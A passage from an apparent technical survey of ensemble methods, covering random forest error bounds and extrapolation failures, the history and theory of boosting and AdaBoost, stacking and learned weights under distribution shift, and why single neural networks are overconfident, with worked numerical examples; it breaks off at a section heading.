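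A much tighter bound holds for numerical predictions. The mean squared error of a large forest is at most r times that of an average tree, where r is now the correlation between the trees' errors. On Boston house prices, r was 0.45 and the average tree's error was 26.3, which gives a limit of 11.8. The forest's out-of-bag error was 11.6. Across the eight data sets, r lay between 0.41 and 0.56, so averaging removed only about half of the error. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because noise in a label adds the same amount to every tree's error.

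Strength and correlation are averages over a particular population of inputs. If a shift in that population reduces the trees' accuracy from 80% to 60%, S falls to 0.2, and the bound rises from 17.8% to 240% even if r stays at 0.1. The result for numerical predictions assumes that each tree is right on average over the population, and a shift can make that assumption false too.

### What a forest's uncertainty estimates measure

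A forest's vote share measures how consistently the training procedure arrives at an answer, which can differ from how often the answer is right. People often read vote shares as probabilities anyway, so that 70 votes out of 100 for "spam" become a 70% chance of spam. In the earlier example, 60% of the trees voted for a category that was correct 90% of the time. Vote shares can also be too high when each leaf contains many examples. If 60% of the emails in a region are spam, nearly every tree may vote "spam" there, even though that answer is wrong 40% of the time. Fully grown trees are less prone to this, because their leaves often contain a single example and their votes vary with the noise in the labels.

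Bagging can estimate the probability of each category by averaging the category proportions in the trees' leaves instead of counting votes. On the simulated waveform data, where the true probabilities are known, Breiman found that bagging reduced the average error of these estimates from 0.189 to 0.124.

For a numerical prediction, the resamples also make it possible to estimate how much the forest's answer would vary with a different training set. Let a be the average prediction of all the trees, and a₋ᵢ the average of those whose resamples omitted example i. If a₋ᵢ is far from a, the forest depends heavily on that one example. The jackknife, a standard statistical method, combines these differences:

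estimated variance = (N − 1)/N × sum over i of (a₋ᵢ − a)²

The method needs many trees, because chance differences between groups of trees otherwise inflate the result. It also assumes the training examples are independent draws from one source. It measures sensitivity to which examples happened to be drawn, so it cannot detect an error that every sample from that source would produce.

### Beyond the training range

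An example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose taxi fares are exactly 2 euros per kilometre, and the training set contains ten trips, one of each whole number of kilometres from 1 to 10. The forest has to predict the fare for a 15-kilometre trip, which is 30 euros.

Every leaf predicts an average of training labels, so no tree can predict more than 20 euros, the highest fare in the training data. In a fully grown tree, a 15-kilometre trip falls in the same leaf as the longest trip in that tree's resample. About 65% of resamples include the 10-kilometre trip, and their trees predict 20 euros. Another 24% have 9 kilometres as their longest trip and predict 18 euros, and most of the rest predict 16. The forest averages these predictions to 19.0 euros, and the standard deviation between trees is 1.6 euros. The true fare for a 50-kilometre trip is 100 euros, but the forest's prediction and the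 standard deviation are the same as for the 15-kilometre trip. Choosing features at random makes no difference because the data has only one feature.

More data of the same kind weaken the warning. With 1,000 trips spaced evenly up to 10 kilometres, nearly all the trees predict between 19.9 and 20 euros for the 15-kilometre trip. Their predictions have a standard deviation of about 0.02 euros, but the error is still 10 euros. The jackknife estimate is also close to zero, because leaving out any one trip barely changes the outermost leaf.

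*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) measured this failure on engineering data. One method it tested, the quantile forest, uses the labels in the leaves to give a range for the true value instead of a single prediction. In one test, the buildings had a larger glazing area than any in the training set, and heating load rises with glazing area. The forest's ranges contained the true heating load for only 2% of those buildings. In another test, on yacht hulls at speeds where resistance rises steeply, the ranges from every tree-based method contained none of the true values. A quantile forest's ranges reflect the spread of labels within leaves, not disagreement between trees, but both stop changing beyond the last split.

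The width of the ranges was also a poor guide to the size of the error. Under the most severe shifts, the median rank correlation between width and error was 0.22 to 0.23 for the tree-based quantile methods, compared with 0.65 for ensembles of neural networks. Using in-distribution data to adjust the ranges did not help, because the adjustment was right only for the region where it was learned.

*Progression* (2024) compared an ordinary random forest with three methods designed to extrapolate better, including its own. In simulations with three shifts well beyond the training data, the ordinary forest had the largest errors each time.

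With many features, trees do not always agree on unfamiliar inputs. Ho warned against measuring agreement on random points far from the data, because the trees' boundaries are arbitrary there and the trees would seem less alike than they are on realistic inputs. An unusual combination of ordinary values can therefore produce disagreement that is useful as a warning. But if one feature keeps increasing while the others stay fixed, the input eventually passes every tree's last split on that feature. After that, the vote shares and the spread stay constant however extreme the input becomes.

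*Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) adapts forests to perform as well as possible in the worst of several training environments, such as different measurement sites. The method needs data from more than one environment, and it protects against poor performance in a new environment only to the extent that the training environments resemble it.

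## Boosting, 1988 to the present

Bagging and random forests grow their trees separately and rely on chance to make them differ. A boosting algorithm trains its members in sequence and focuses each new one on the examples the earlier ones got wrong. Boosting began as an answer to a theoretical question. In 1988, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether a weak learner can always be turned into a strong learner. A weak learner is a training procedure that produces classifiers only slightly better than a coin toss, right on perhaps 51% of inputs. A strong learner reaches any desired accuracy if it has enough data.

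Kearns (1988), in *Thoughts on Hypothesis Boosting*, constructed a case in which the obvious approach, running the weak learner many times and taking a majority vote, fails. Each input has five yes-or-no features and is positive if it has feature 1. The learner begins by requiring all five features and drops a requirement whenever a positive example lacks that feature. It stops once its rule accepts slightly more than half of the positive examples. Only 1% of positive examples lack feature 5, and at least 99% of runs stop while still requiring it, so the majority rejects those examples however many runs are combined. Kearns suggested training each new rule on the failures of earlier ones, but could not yet prove that this would work.

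### Schapire's vote of three

Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that every weak learner can become a strong one. His construction combines three classifiers:

1. Train the first on the original data.
2. Train the second on a mixture in which half of the weight lies on inputs that the first gets wrong.
3. Train the third only on inputs on which the first two disagree.
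4. Take the majority vote.

Suppose each classifier has error rate a on the data it was trained for. The second classifier's error then has two parts: u, on inputs that the first also gets wrong, and v, on inputs that the first gets right, with u + v = a. To return to the original proportions, multiply u by 2a and v by 2(1 − a). Both classifiers are wrong with probability 2au. They disagree with probability (a − 2au) + 2(1 − a)v, and the third is wrong on a share a of those inputs. The majority's error rate is therefore

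2au + a[(a − 2au) + 2(1 − a)v] = a² + 2a(1 − a)(u + v) = 3a² − 2a³

This is also the error rate of a majority vote of three voters who err independently. At a = 0.1, it is 2.8%, as in the earlier example of a vote of three. Schapire's choice of training data makes the majority this accurate without the assumption that errors are independent.

Each of the three classifiers can itself be a vote of three. Successive levels of voting reduce an initial error rate of 40% to 35.2%, 28.4%, 19.7%, 10.1%, 2.8% and 0.24%. Six levels use up to 3⁶ = 729 weak classifiers.

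The proof requires the weak learner to beat chance on every reweighting of the inputs. Kearns illustrates why with a case in which 1% of the inputs in each category are recognisable at a glance, and classifying the rest means solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable. A learner that guesses on the rest is right 50.5% of the time, but boosting cannot improve it, because the learner does no better than chance on the hard inputs. Schapire's calculation also applies only to inputs in their original proportions. If inputs that the first two classifiers both misclassify become more common, the majority vote is wrong more often too.

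### AdaBoost

Freund and Schapire replaced the nested votes with a single weighted vote in AdaBoost, which won them the Gödel Prize in 2003. Label the two categories +1 and −1. The algorithm, as Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, states it, has five steps:

1. Give each of the N training examples a weight of 1/N.
2. Train a member h on the weighted examples and add up the weights of its mistakes. The total is its error, ε.
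3. Give the member a voting weight of α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε).
4. Multiply the weight of each mistake by e^α and every other weight by e^(−α), then rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. The ensemble's score F(x) is the sum of α·h(x) over all members, and its prediction is the sign of F(x).

Suppose there are ten examples and the first member gets three wrong. Then ε = 0.3 and α = ½ ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.42. The weight of each mistake rises from 0.1 to 0.153, and each other weight falls to 0.065. The ten weights add up to 0.917, and dividing by that total gives 0.167 for each mistake and 0.071 for each of the rest. The three mistakes now carry half the total weight, as in Schapire's second step. The first member is therefore no better than a coin toss on the new weights, and the next member has to find a different rule.

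The algorithm's training error is at most the product of the Zs from all the rounds, where Z is the total by which step 4 divides the weights in a round. After the last round, an example with input x and label y has weight exp(−y·F(x)) / (N × product of the Zs). The weights sum to 1, so the average of exp(−y·F(x)) over the training set equals the product of the Zs. This average is at least as large as the training error, because exp(−y·F(x)) is at least 1 for every misclassified example and positive for the others.

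In each round, Z = (1 − ε)e^(−α) + εe^α, which simplifies to 2√(ε(1 − ε)). Define the member's edge as γ = ½ − ε, its advantage over chance. Then Z = √(1 − 4γ²), which is at most exp(−2γ²), and multiplying over all rounds gives

training error ≤ exp(−2 × sum of squared edges)

With an edge of 0.1 in every round, the training error after T rounds is at most exp(−0.02T). On 1,000 training examples, a training error below 1/1,000 must be zero. The bound reaches 1/1,000 at T = ln(1,000)/0.02 ≈ 345.4, so 346 rounds are enough to guarantee zero training error.

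The expression exp(−2Tγ²) is also a standard upper bound on the error of a majority vote by T independent voters, each right with probability ½ + γ. AdaBoost therefore has, on its training set, the kind of guarantee that N-version programming would have had if the versions had failed independently. In practice, edges tend to shrink as the weight moves to the hardest examples. The bound also does not apply to inputs outside the training set.

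### Why test error kept falling

In many early experiments, larger ensembles did not do worse on new inputs, although researchers had expected them to start memorising their training data at some point. Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998), in *Boosting the Margin*, boosted decision trees on images of letters. Training error reached zero after five trees, but test error fell from 8.4% at that point to 3.1% after 1,000 trees. A single tree had a test error of 13.8%, and bagging 1,000 trees reduced it to 6.6%.

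Their explanation uses the same margin as Breiman's bound for forests, the right category's lead in the vote, except that each member's vote is weighted. Training error does not distinguish a training example with a margin of 0.01 from one with a margin of 0.9, because both count as correct. On the letter data, 7.7% of training examples had margins below 0.5 after five rounds, and none did after 100.

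Large margins matter because they make a large ensemble behave like a small one. Draw n members at random, with probabilities proportional to their voting weights. For a given example, the chance that the small group's margin falls short of the full ensemble's by more than θ/2 is at most exp(−nθ²/8). With θ = 0.5 and n = 200, that is about 0.2%. An ensemble of 1,000 trees with margins above 0.5 therefore votes much like 200 of its trees. The resulting bound is

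test error ≤ share of training examples with margin at most θ + a term of order √(d/(mθ²))

where m is the number of training examples and d measures the complexity of the members. (The second term leaves out logarithmic factors.) The number of members does not appear. Schapire and colleagues describe their bounds as too loose for practical numerical predictions.

Breiman (1999), in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, challenged this account with arc-gv, an algorithm that aims to make the smallest margin in the training set as large as possible. Arc-gv produced larger margins than AdaBoost but usually had a higher test error, and Breiman concluded that the explanation was incomplete. Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated the comparison over 500 rounds of boosting, using trees with exactly 16 leaves. The table gives averages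 over ten random splits of the data.

| Data set | Test error, AdaBoost | Test error, arc-gv | Smallest margin, AdaBoost | Smallest margin, arc-gv | Tree depth, AdaBoost | Tree depth, arc-gv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 3.04% | 0.61 | 0.64 | 7.86 | 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 3.46% | 7.69% | 0.77 | 0.97 | 7.23 | 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96% | 1.76% | 0.88 | 0.95 | 7.41 | 7.47 |
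| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04% | 2.38% | 0.49 | 0.53 | 6.70 | 7.39 |
| Splice (DNA) | 3.18% | 3.45% | 0.42 | 0.46 | 6.67 | 7.12 |

Reyzin and Schapire point to the depth of the trees. Arc-gv achieved its margins with deeper trees, which use longer chains of questions and are more prone to memorising. These trees are more complex, and the bound depends on complexity as well as margins. This explanation fits some rows better than others. On the digits 1 and 7, the depths are almost identical, yet arc-gv's error is nearly twice AdaBoost's.

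They then used decision stumps, trees with a single question, so that all members were equally complex. AdaBoost still had the lower test error on four of the five data sets. Its average margins were between 0.20 and 0.36, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 for arc-gv, which had raised the smallest margins while lowering the others. Margins as a whole therefore remain a plausible part of the explanation, but maximising the smallest one is a poor way to train an ensemble.

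Recent theory has made the account more precise. Høgsgaard shows that AdaBoost's test error is at most of the order of

d·ln(nγ²/d)/(nγ²) + ln(1/δ)/n

where n is now the number of training examples, γ is an edge that every member reaches and δ is the chance that the bound fails. In the main term, doubling the edge is worth as much as four times the data. The result needs ln(n)/γ² rounds, or 691 in the example with 1,000 points, which is twice as many as it takes to fit them. Earlier work had constructed cases in which the error is at least this large, so nobody can improve the general rate except by a constant factor. Other methods can do slightly better. *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (2025) proves that a majority vote of three large-margin classifiers reaches the best possible expected error for any algorithm that boosts weak learners. All these results assume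 that training and test examples come from the same distribution, so none of them gives a guarantee under shift.

### Gradient boosting and XGBoost

Mukherjee, Rudin and Schapire (2013) describe AdaBoost as a method for reducing the exponential loss, the average of exp(−y·F(x)), one member at a time. The slope of this loss at an example shows how much a small change in the score would help there. Apart from its sign, it is proportional to the example's weight in AdaBoost. In *Greedy Function Approximation* (2001), the statistician Jerome Friedman extended the idea to any loss with a slope:

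1. Start with the single constant prediction that gives the lowest loss.
2. For each training example, compute the negative gradient, the direction and rate of change in the prediction that would reduce the loss fastest.
3. Fit a small tree to these numbers.
4. Add the tree's output, multiplied by a learning rate such as 0.1, to the current prediction, and return to step 2.

For squared error, the negative gradient is proportional to the remaining error, which is the true value minus the current prediction. For the ten taxi trips from the previous section, with fares of 2 euros per kilometre, the first prediction is the mean fare, 11 euros, and the remaining errors run from −9 to +9. The best single split separates the trips of up to 5 kilometres, whose average error is −5, from the longer ones, whose average error is +5. At a learning rate of 0.1, the predictions become 10.5 and 11.5 euros,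 and the next tree fits the errors that are left. A smaller learning rate requires more trees but usually gives a lower test error.

XGBoost, which Chen and Guestrin published in 2016, also uses the second derivative of the loss and penalises complicated trees. It adds up the first derivatives (G) and second derivatives (H) of the loss over the examples in each leaf, and sets the leaf's value to −G/(H + λ), where λ controls the penalty. Suppose the current prediction is a 50% chance of spam and a leaf contains four emails, three of them spam. For log loss, G = −1 and H = 1, so with λ = 1 the leaf's value is 0.5, half of what it would be without the penalty. With 400 emails in the same proportions, the value is 0.99. The penalty therefore mostly shrinks the values of leaves with few examples. XGBoost also drops splits that bring too little improvement, learns which branch to use when a feature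 is missing, and runs fast on large data sets.

In a gradient-boosted ensemble, each tree after the first predicts the error left by the trees before it, so the spread of the trees' outputs does not measure uncertainty the way it can in a forest. An engineer who wants to use disagreement as a warning has to train several boosted ensembles and compare their predictions. Like forests, boosted trees predict a constant beyond the training range, so they would put the 15-kilometre trip at no more than about 20 euros.

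### Mislabelled examples

AdaBoost's focus on mistakes becomes a weakness when the labels are wrong. If every member has an error of 0.3, each round multiplies the weight of an example that all of them misclassify by 1.67, and the weight of one that all of them classify correctly by 0.71. After five rounds, the first example has 69 times as much weight as the second. If its label is wrong, this extra weight pushes later members to reproduce the wrong label.

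Dietterich (2000) compared boosting with bagging and with randomised trees. Boosting was the most accurate when there was little or no label noise, but bagging was much better when there was substantial noise. In Breiman's test, changing 5% of the labels raised AdaBoost's error by more than 40% on two of the nine data sets but affected random forests only slightly.

Long and Servedio (2010) proved that the problem is not specific to AdaBoost. It affects every boosting algorithm that reduces a convex loss, meaning one that never curves downwards, of a broad class that includes the exponential loss. For any rate of random label noise above zero, there is a data set that such an algorithm learns when the labels are clean but on which it does no better than chance with the noise. Their construction needs only two rules and four equally common inputs, all of them truly positive:

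| Input | Output of rule 1 | Output of rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| D | 0.02 | −0.02 |

Rule 1 alone classifies all four correctly. When 10% of the labels are flipped at random, a large weight on rule 1 raises the exponential loss on the flipped copies of A, and the total loss is lowest at weights of about 1.17 for rule 1 and 5.16 for rule 2. Rule 2 gets its weight because it raises the score of B, but it also lowers the scores of C and D to about −0.08, so the ensemble is wrong on half of the inputs. More data with the same noise does not help.

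This is a worst case with very restricted members. A tree that could separate the four inputs would give each its own score and classify all of them correctly, since 90% of the labels are right. Algorithms with non-convex losses, such as BrownBoost, avoid the problem by eventually reducing the weight of examples that members keep misclassifying.

### Scores that are poor probabilities

AdaBoost's score F can be turned into a probability in two natural ways, which can give very different answers. One uses the expected exponential loss, which is p·e^(−F) + (1 − p)·e^F at an input where the true probability of the positive category is p. This loss is lowest at F = ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), so p = 1/(1 + e^(−2F)). The formula assumes that the ensemble has found the score with the lowest expected loss, but on a training set that it can fit perfectly, AdaBoost keeps pushing the scores further from zero.

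In the example with 346 rounds and an edge of 0.1, each member has a voting weight of 0.203, and the weights total about 70. An email with a margin of 0.1 in favour of spam has a score of 7, which the formula converts to a probability of 99.9999%, even though its weighted vote share is only 55%. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) found that the vote shares of boosted trees lie too far from 0 and 1. A correction fitted on held-out data made the trees' probabilities among the best of the methods they compared. Such a correction is reliable only for data like those used to fit it. Gradient boosting with log loss outputs probabilities directly, but it too can become overconfident if trained for too long.

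### Boosted trees on shifted tables

Boosted trees are still a standard choice for tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column a feature. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) tested 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. The test cases came from different groups than the training cases. The table shows the accuracy lost on six of the tasks by the better of two tuned boosting models, XGBoost and LightGBM.

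| Prediction | What differs between the groups | Loss of accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a student's next answer is correct | School | 34.5 |
| Whether a borrower repays a home-equity loan | Estimated risk level | 22.6 |
| Whether a person has public health insurance | Disability status | 14.5 |
| Whether a diabetic patient returns to hospital within 30 days | Source of admission | 5.9 |
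| Whether a person has a diabetes diagnosis | Race | 4.5 |
| Whether an employed adult earns at least $56,000 | Region | 1.3 |

The median loss in accuracy over the 15 tasks was 5.1 points. Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks on which well-tuned models lost a significant amount, so this figure does not measure the loss from a typical shift.

Across tasks and methods, accuracy on the shifted data rose with in-distribution accuracy, with a correlation of 0.81. No method consistently beat the baselines, which were three boosted-tree programs and a plain neural network. Some methods designed for robustness narrowed the gap between the two accuracies but had lower in-distribution accuracy. Boosted trees therefore did well under shift to the extent that they were accurate in-distribution. The study provides no evidence that they have effective robustness, which is accuracy under shift beyond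 what in-distribution accuracy would predict.

The size of the loss was closely related to changes in how common each category was. Together with in-distribution accuracy, these changes explained 99% of the variance in accuracy on the shifted data. For example, a model that is right about 95% of borrowers who repay and 60% of those who default is 91.5% accurate if 10% default, but 77.5% accurate if half do, even though its accuracy within each group stays the same. The methods in the study that are meant to handle such changes did not reduce the losses.

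The TabReD benchmark of Rubachev and colleagues (2025) uses eight industrial data sets to test models on records later than those they were trained on. Boosted trees and simple neural networks did best, while several more elaborate neural networks lost the advantage they had shown on other benchmarks. The methods also ranked differently than they did on random splits of the same data, so a developer who chooses a model by its score on a random split may not get the one that works best on later records.

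## Stacking and learned weights, 1992 to 2026

A developer may have a random forest, a boosted ensemble and a neural network that all learned from the same data. Averaging them gives a poor model as much influence as a good one, and keeping only the best throws away whatever the others got right. Wolpert (1992), in *Stacked Generalization*, proposed training a second model to combine the members' predictions. The method, now usually called stacking, has four steps:

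1. Split the training set into parts, or folds, for example five.
2. Train every member on four folds and record its predictions for the fifth. Repeat this with each fold left out in turn.
3. Train a second model whose inputs are the recorded predictions and whose target is the true answer.
4. Train the members again on the whole training set. For a new input, pass their predictions to the second model, whose output is the ensemble's prediction.

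Wolpert left out one example at a time. He pointed out that picking the member with the lowest held-out error is a special case of stacking, in which one member gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0. Stacking can also improve a single member if the second model learns to predict that member's errors on held-out examples and corrects for them.

### Why the predictions must be held out

Wolpert notes that a look-up table can reproduce a training set perfectly. A second model trained on the members' predictions for that same data would therefore give the most weight to whichever member had memorised the most.

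Suppose taxi fares are 2 euros per kilometre, plus or minus 1 euro depending on traffic, and the training set contains four trips. One member is a nearest-neighbour model, which copies the fare of the most similar trip. The other is a proportional rule, which multiplies the distance by a rate fitted to its training data. The table gives fares and predictions in euros.

| Distance | Fare | Nearest neighbour, trip included | Nearest neighbour, trip held out | Rule, trip included | Rule, trip held out |
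|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2.04 | 2.07 |
| 2 km | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4.09 | 4.00 |
| 4 km | 7 | 7 | 11 | 8.17 | 8.80 |
| 5 km | 11 | 11 | 7 | 10.22 | 9.29 |
| Mean squared error | | 0 | 16 | 0.98 | 2.08 |

If the training data include the trip being predicted, the nearest-neighbour model finds that trip and makes no errors, so the second model would give it all the weight. On held-out trips, the nearest-neighbour model's mean squared error is nearly eight times that of the rule.

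### Non-negative weights and the super learner

The second model is often a weighted sum, and in 1996 Breiman required its weights to be non-negative. The taxi example shows why. If the weights must add up to 1 but may be negative, the best fit to the held-out predictions is −0.51 for the nearest-neighbour model and 1.51 for the rule. The two members err in the same direction on all four trips, so subtracting some of one from the other cancels part of the error, and the mean squared error falls from 2.08 to 0.31. But for a 30-kilometre trip, which should cost about 60 euros, the rule predicts 61 euros, the nearest-neighbour model 11 and the weighted sum 87.

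If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, the combined prediction always lies between the members' lowest and highest predictions. In the example, these constraints put all the weight on the rule. The problem is common because members that predict the same quantity tend to make highly correlated predictions. There was less guidance for classification. Ting and Witten (1999), in *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, write that people had considered the choice of the second model and its inputs a "black art".

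Van der Laan, Polley and Hubbard (2007), in *Super Learner*, gave stacking a theoretical guarantee. They compared it with a hypothetical oracle that knows the true error of every candidate combination and picks the best. As the training set grows, the super learner, which picks the combination with the lowest held-out error, does about as well as the oracle. But if all the candidates are poor, the oracle's choice is poor too.

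The guarantee also assumes that future data come from the same source as the training data. Davies and van der Laan (2016), in *Optimal Spatial Prediction Using Ensemble Machine Learning*, discuss its assumptions in order to apply the method to spatial data, where nearby measurements tend to be alike. Wolpert had already noted that stacking relies on held-out performance accurately predicting performance elsewhere, and that a single member will sometimes do better.

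### What ensembling adds on tabular data

AutoGluon, an open-source program for building predictive models from tables, automates much of this work. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) used AutoGluon's framework to measure how much ensembling adds. For most of the 16 kinds of model they tested, they tried the default settings and 200 random combinations of settings, such as learning rate or tree depth. For nearly every combination, they trained eight copies of the model, each with a different eighth of the training data held out, and averaged the copies' predictions.

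They then combined the models of each kind that had different settings, using a method that Caruana and colleagues published in 2004. The method starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds whichever model most improves the score on the held-out predictions. The same model can be added several times, and its weight is its share of the additions, so no weight can be negative.

The table shows results over 51 data sets as Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. A default random forest has 1,000 points, and a model rated 400 points above another should beat it about ten times out of eleven. "Tuned" means that Erickson and colleagues used the single combination of settings with the best held-out score.

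| Model | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled | Gain from ensembling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1246 | 1349 | 1569 | 220 |
| TabM (neural network) | 1348 | 1455 | 1552 | 97 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 | 82 |
| Random forest | 1000 | 1150 | 1201 | 51 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1229 | 1409 | 1446 | 37 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1432 | 1475 | 1489 | 14 |

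By the Elo formula, a 220-point gain means the ensembled RealMLP should beat the tuned one on about 78% of data sets. CatBoost's 14-point gain is within the margin of error. Without ensembling, CatBoost would have ranked first, so a developer who compares only single models may pick a different model than one who compares ensembles.

Elo ratings count wins without measuring their size. Measured by error, the best method on each data set was on average 9.8% better than the tuned RealMLP and 6.4% better than the ensembled one. The ensembled version took about 20 times as long to make predictions.

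A simulated ensemble of all the models did better than any single kind of model and better than AutoGluon's own pipeline, which had four hours to train on each data set. But the highest-rated models did not always get the largest weights. Erickson and colleagues think this is probably because the weighting method gives more weight to models that do better on the held-out data than on the test data, which would mean that some of the weight reflects luck.

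TabPFNv2 is a neural network already trained on other tables. On the 33 data sets small enough for it, an ensemble made up only of TabPFNv2 models beat AutoGluon. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims, still lists the need for ensembling among TabArena's key findings.

All of these gains were measured on data from the same distribution as the training data. Erickson and colleagues excluded data sets that were time-dependent or had distribution shifts, and only 51 of the 1,053 they examined met all their criteria. Weights chosen on held-out data could become outdated on later records, as the ranking of methods did in the TabReD tests.

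### When the best member changes

Suppose that two models forecast the temperature. Model A relies on a nearby weather station and has a mean squared error of 1. Model B relies on a regional simulation and has a mean squared error of 4. If their errors average zero and are uncorrelated, a weighted sum with weight w on A has a mean squared error of

w² × (A's error) + (1 − w)² × (B's error)

This is lowest at w = 0.8. Suppose either the station or the simulation then becomes unreliable, but the weights don't change.

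| | A's error | B's error | Learned weights (0.8 and 0.2) | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 1 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| The station becomes unreliable | 16 | 4 | 10.40 | 5.00 |
| The simulation becomes unreliable | 1 | 16 | 1.28 | 4.25 |

If A gets worse, the learned weights do much worse than the plain average, and worse than B alone. The plain average does better than the learned weights as soon as A's error passes 2.15, when A is still clearly the better model. At that point the best weight on A is 0.65, halfway between the plain average's 0.5 and the learned 0.8. If B gets worse instead, the learned weights beat the plain average.

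A plain average therefore hedges against not knowing which member a shift will affect, but it does this poorly if most members are likely to fail, because those members make up most of the total weight.

### Choosing weights with shift in mind

Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, choose weights so that performance declines slowly as the data change. Their method deals with label shift, a change in the mix of categories. For weights w, let r_j(w) be the ensemble's average error on category j. They measure error with the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth, where the right category counts as 1 and the others as 0. If category j makes up a share q_j of the data, the overall error is

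R(w, q) = sum over j of q_j·r_j(w)

The user sets a target error τ, somewhat above the error that the ensemble can reach on data like the training set. The fragility of the weights is the smallest κ for which

R(w, q) ≤ τ + κ·D(q, q₀) for every possible mix q

Here q₀ is the mix in the training data, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of q_j·ln(q_j/q₀_j). D is zero when the two mixes are identical and grows as they become more different. The algorithm searches for the weights with the lowest fragility.

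For example, suppose that 10% of the training data belong to a rare category and that τ = 0.3 and κ = 0.2. If every future input belongs to the rare category, D = ln(1/0.1) = 2.30, and the error is at most 0.3 + 0.2 × 2.30 = 0.76.

The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first finds the most damaging mix for the current weights by multiplying each category's original share by exp(r_j/κ) and rescaling the shares to sum to 1. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on that mix, with a penalty for large changes.

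Cetinkaya and colleagues tested the method on eight language models used as classifiers. In two of the tests, they changed the mix of categories in steps until the test set contained only the category that was hardest for the models. In a third, the models had to find a letter among 500 pieces of irrelevant text. The letter was at the end of the text when the algorithm set the weights and in the middle when the models were tested. The table compares the method's accuracy with that of a plain average and of weights that minimise average loss on the training set, which is close to standard stacking.

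| Test | Plain average | Standard learned weights | Robust Satisficing Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, no shift | 52.1% | 52.9% | 48.0% |
| Film reviews, hardest category only | 25.1% | 28.3% | 36.3% |
| Types of question, no shift | 77.6% | 78.5% | 77.6% |
| Types of question, hardest category only | 61.7% | 67.1% | 72.0% |
| Hidden letter, moved to the middle | 48.6% | 80.1% | 86.7% |

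The plain average did worst of the three under every shift, unlike in the forecasting example where A fails. On the hardest category of film reviews, six of the eight members were right less than 30% of the time, and averaging gave those six most of the weight. In the letter test, the standard weights did far better than the plain average, even though the algorithm had chosen them with the letter at the end.

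The new method's advantage depends on the size of the shift. When the hardest category replaced 31% of the film reviews, the standard weights were still ahead, by 45.3% to 44.2%. At 45%, the new method led by 42.5% to 41.7%. A developer who expects only small changes would lose accuracy by using the new method.

On film reviews, one member, GPT-OSS-20b, did almost as well alone as the ensemble, averaging 39.9% over all the steps compared with 40.3%. It scored 48.8% without a shift and 35.2% on the hardest category. On types of question, the ensemble's average was 2.8 points higher than the best single member's.

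Cetinkaya and colleagues also tested two shifts they had not constructed themselves. On news headlines from later years, the new method was right 78.8% of the time and the standard weights 78.1%. On online comments about different demographic groups, its accuracy for the worst-served group was 59.7%, compared with 56.8% for the standard weights. They report no plain average for either test.

Some of the choices in these experiments may favour the new method. Cetinkaya and colleagues set the target τ separately for each data set, as high as the calculation allowed, but ran the competing methods with fixed settings. For the letter test, they replaced one of the eight models, Gemma-3-12B, because it performed too well under the shift for the comparison to be informative, but a developer with such a model could use it alone.

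The mathematical guarantee covers only changes in the proportions of categories or other fixed groups. It assumes that the members do as well within each group as before, so it does not cover new kinds of input within a category, such as snow on road signs. The method also needs a full set of probabilities from every member, which some commercial models do not provide. If every member gives the same wrong category a higher probability than the right one, every weighted average with non-negative weights does too.

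## Deep ensembles and their first tests under shift, 2017 to 2020

Stacking and weighting combine their members' probabilities, and a neural network trained in the usual way often gives probabilities that are too high. Deep ensembles reduce this overconfidence simply by training the same network several times from different random starts and averaging the results.

### Why a single network is overconfident

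A classification network scores every category and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. With two categories, the probabilities depend only on the gap g between the scores, and the higher-scoring category has probability 1/(1 + e^(−g)).

Training reduces the negative log-likelihood on the training set. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, doubling the weights in its last layer doubles every gap and lowers the loss without changing any answer. The weights therefore keep growing during training, as Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) observed in *Deep Ensembles*. The table shows the effect for a network that has the same gap on every input and is right on 90% of new inputs.

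| Gap | Stated confidence | Loss on the training set | Loss on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.127 | 0.327 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.418 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 0.800 |

Guo and colleagues recommended a simple fix called temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number, T, chosen to minimise the loss on held-out data. When the gap is 4, T = 1.82 reduces it to 2.2 and lowers the confidence to 90%, which matches the accuracy. Accuracy does not change because the categories stay in the same order.

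However, T is right only for data like those used to choose it. Suppose fog reduces the network's accuracy to 60% and the gap stays at 4. The scaled network's confidence is still 90%, and lowering it to 60% would require T = 9.9. In practice, gaps often shrink on damaged images, but not necessarily by enough.

A network's confidence can also rise as inputs move away from the training data. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive signals on unchanged and output zero for negative ones. Far from the training data, such a network's class scores change linearly as the input moves further in one direction, so the gap between the highest score and the others usually keeps growing and the confidence approaches 100%. A random forest's vote shares stay constant beyond the last split.

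### The recipe

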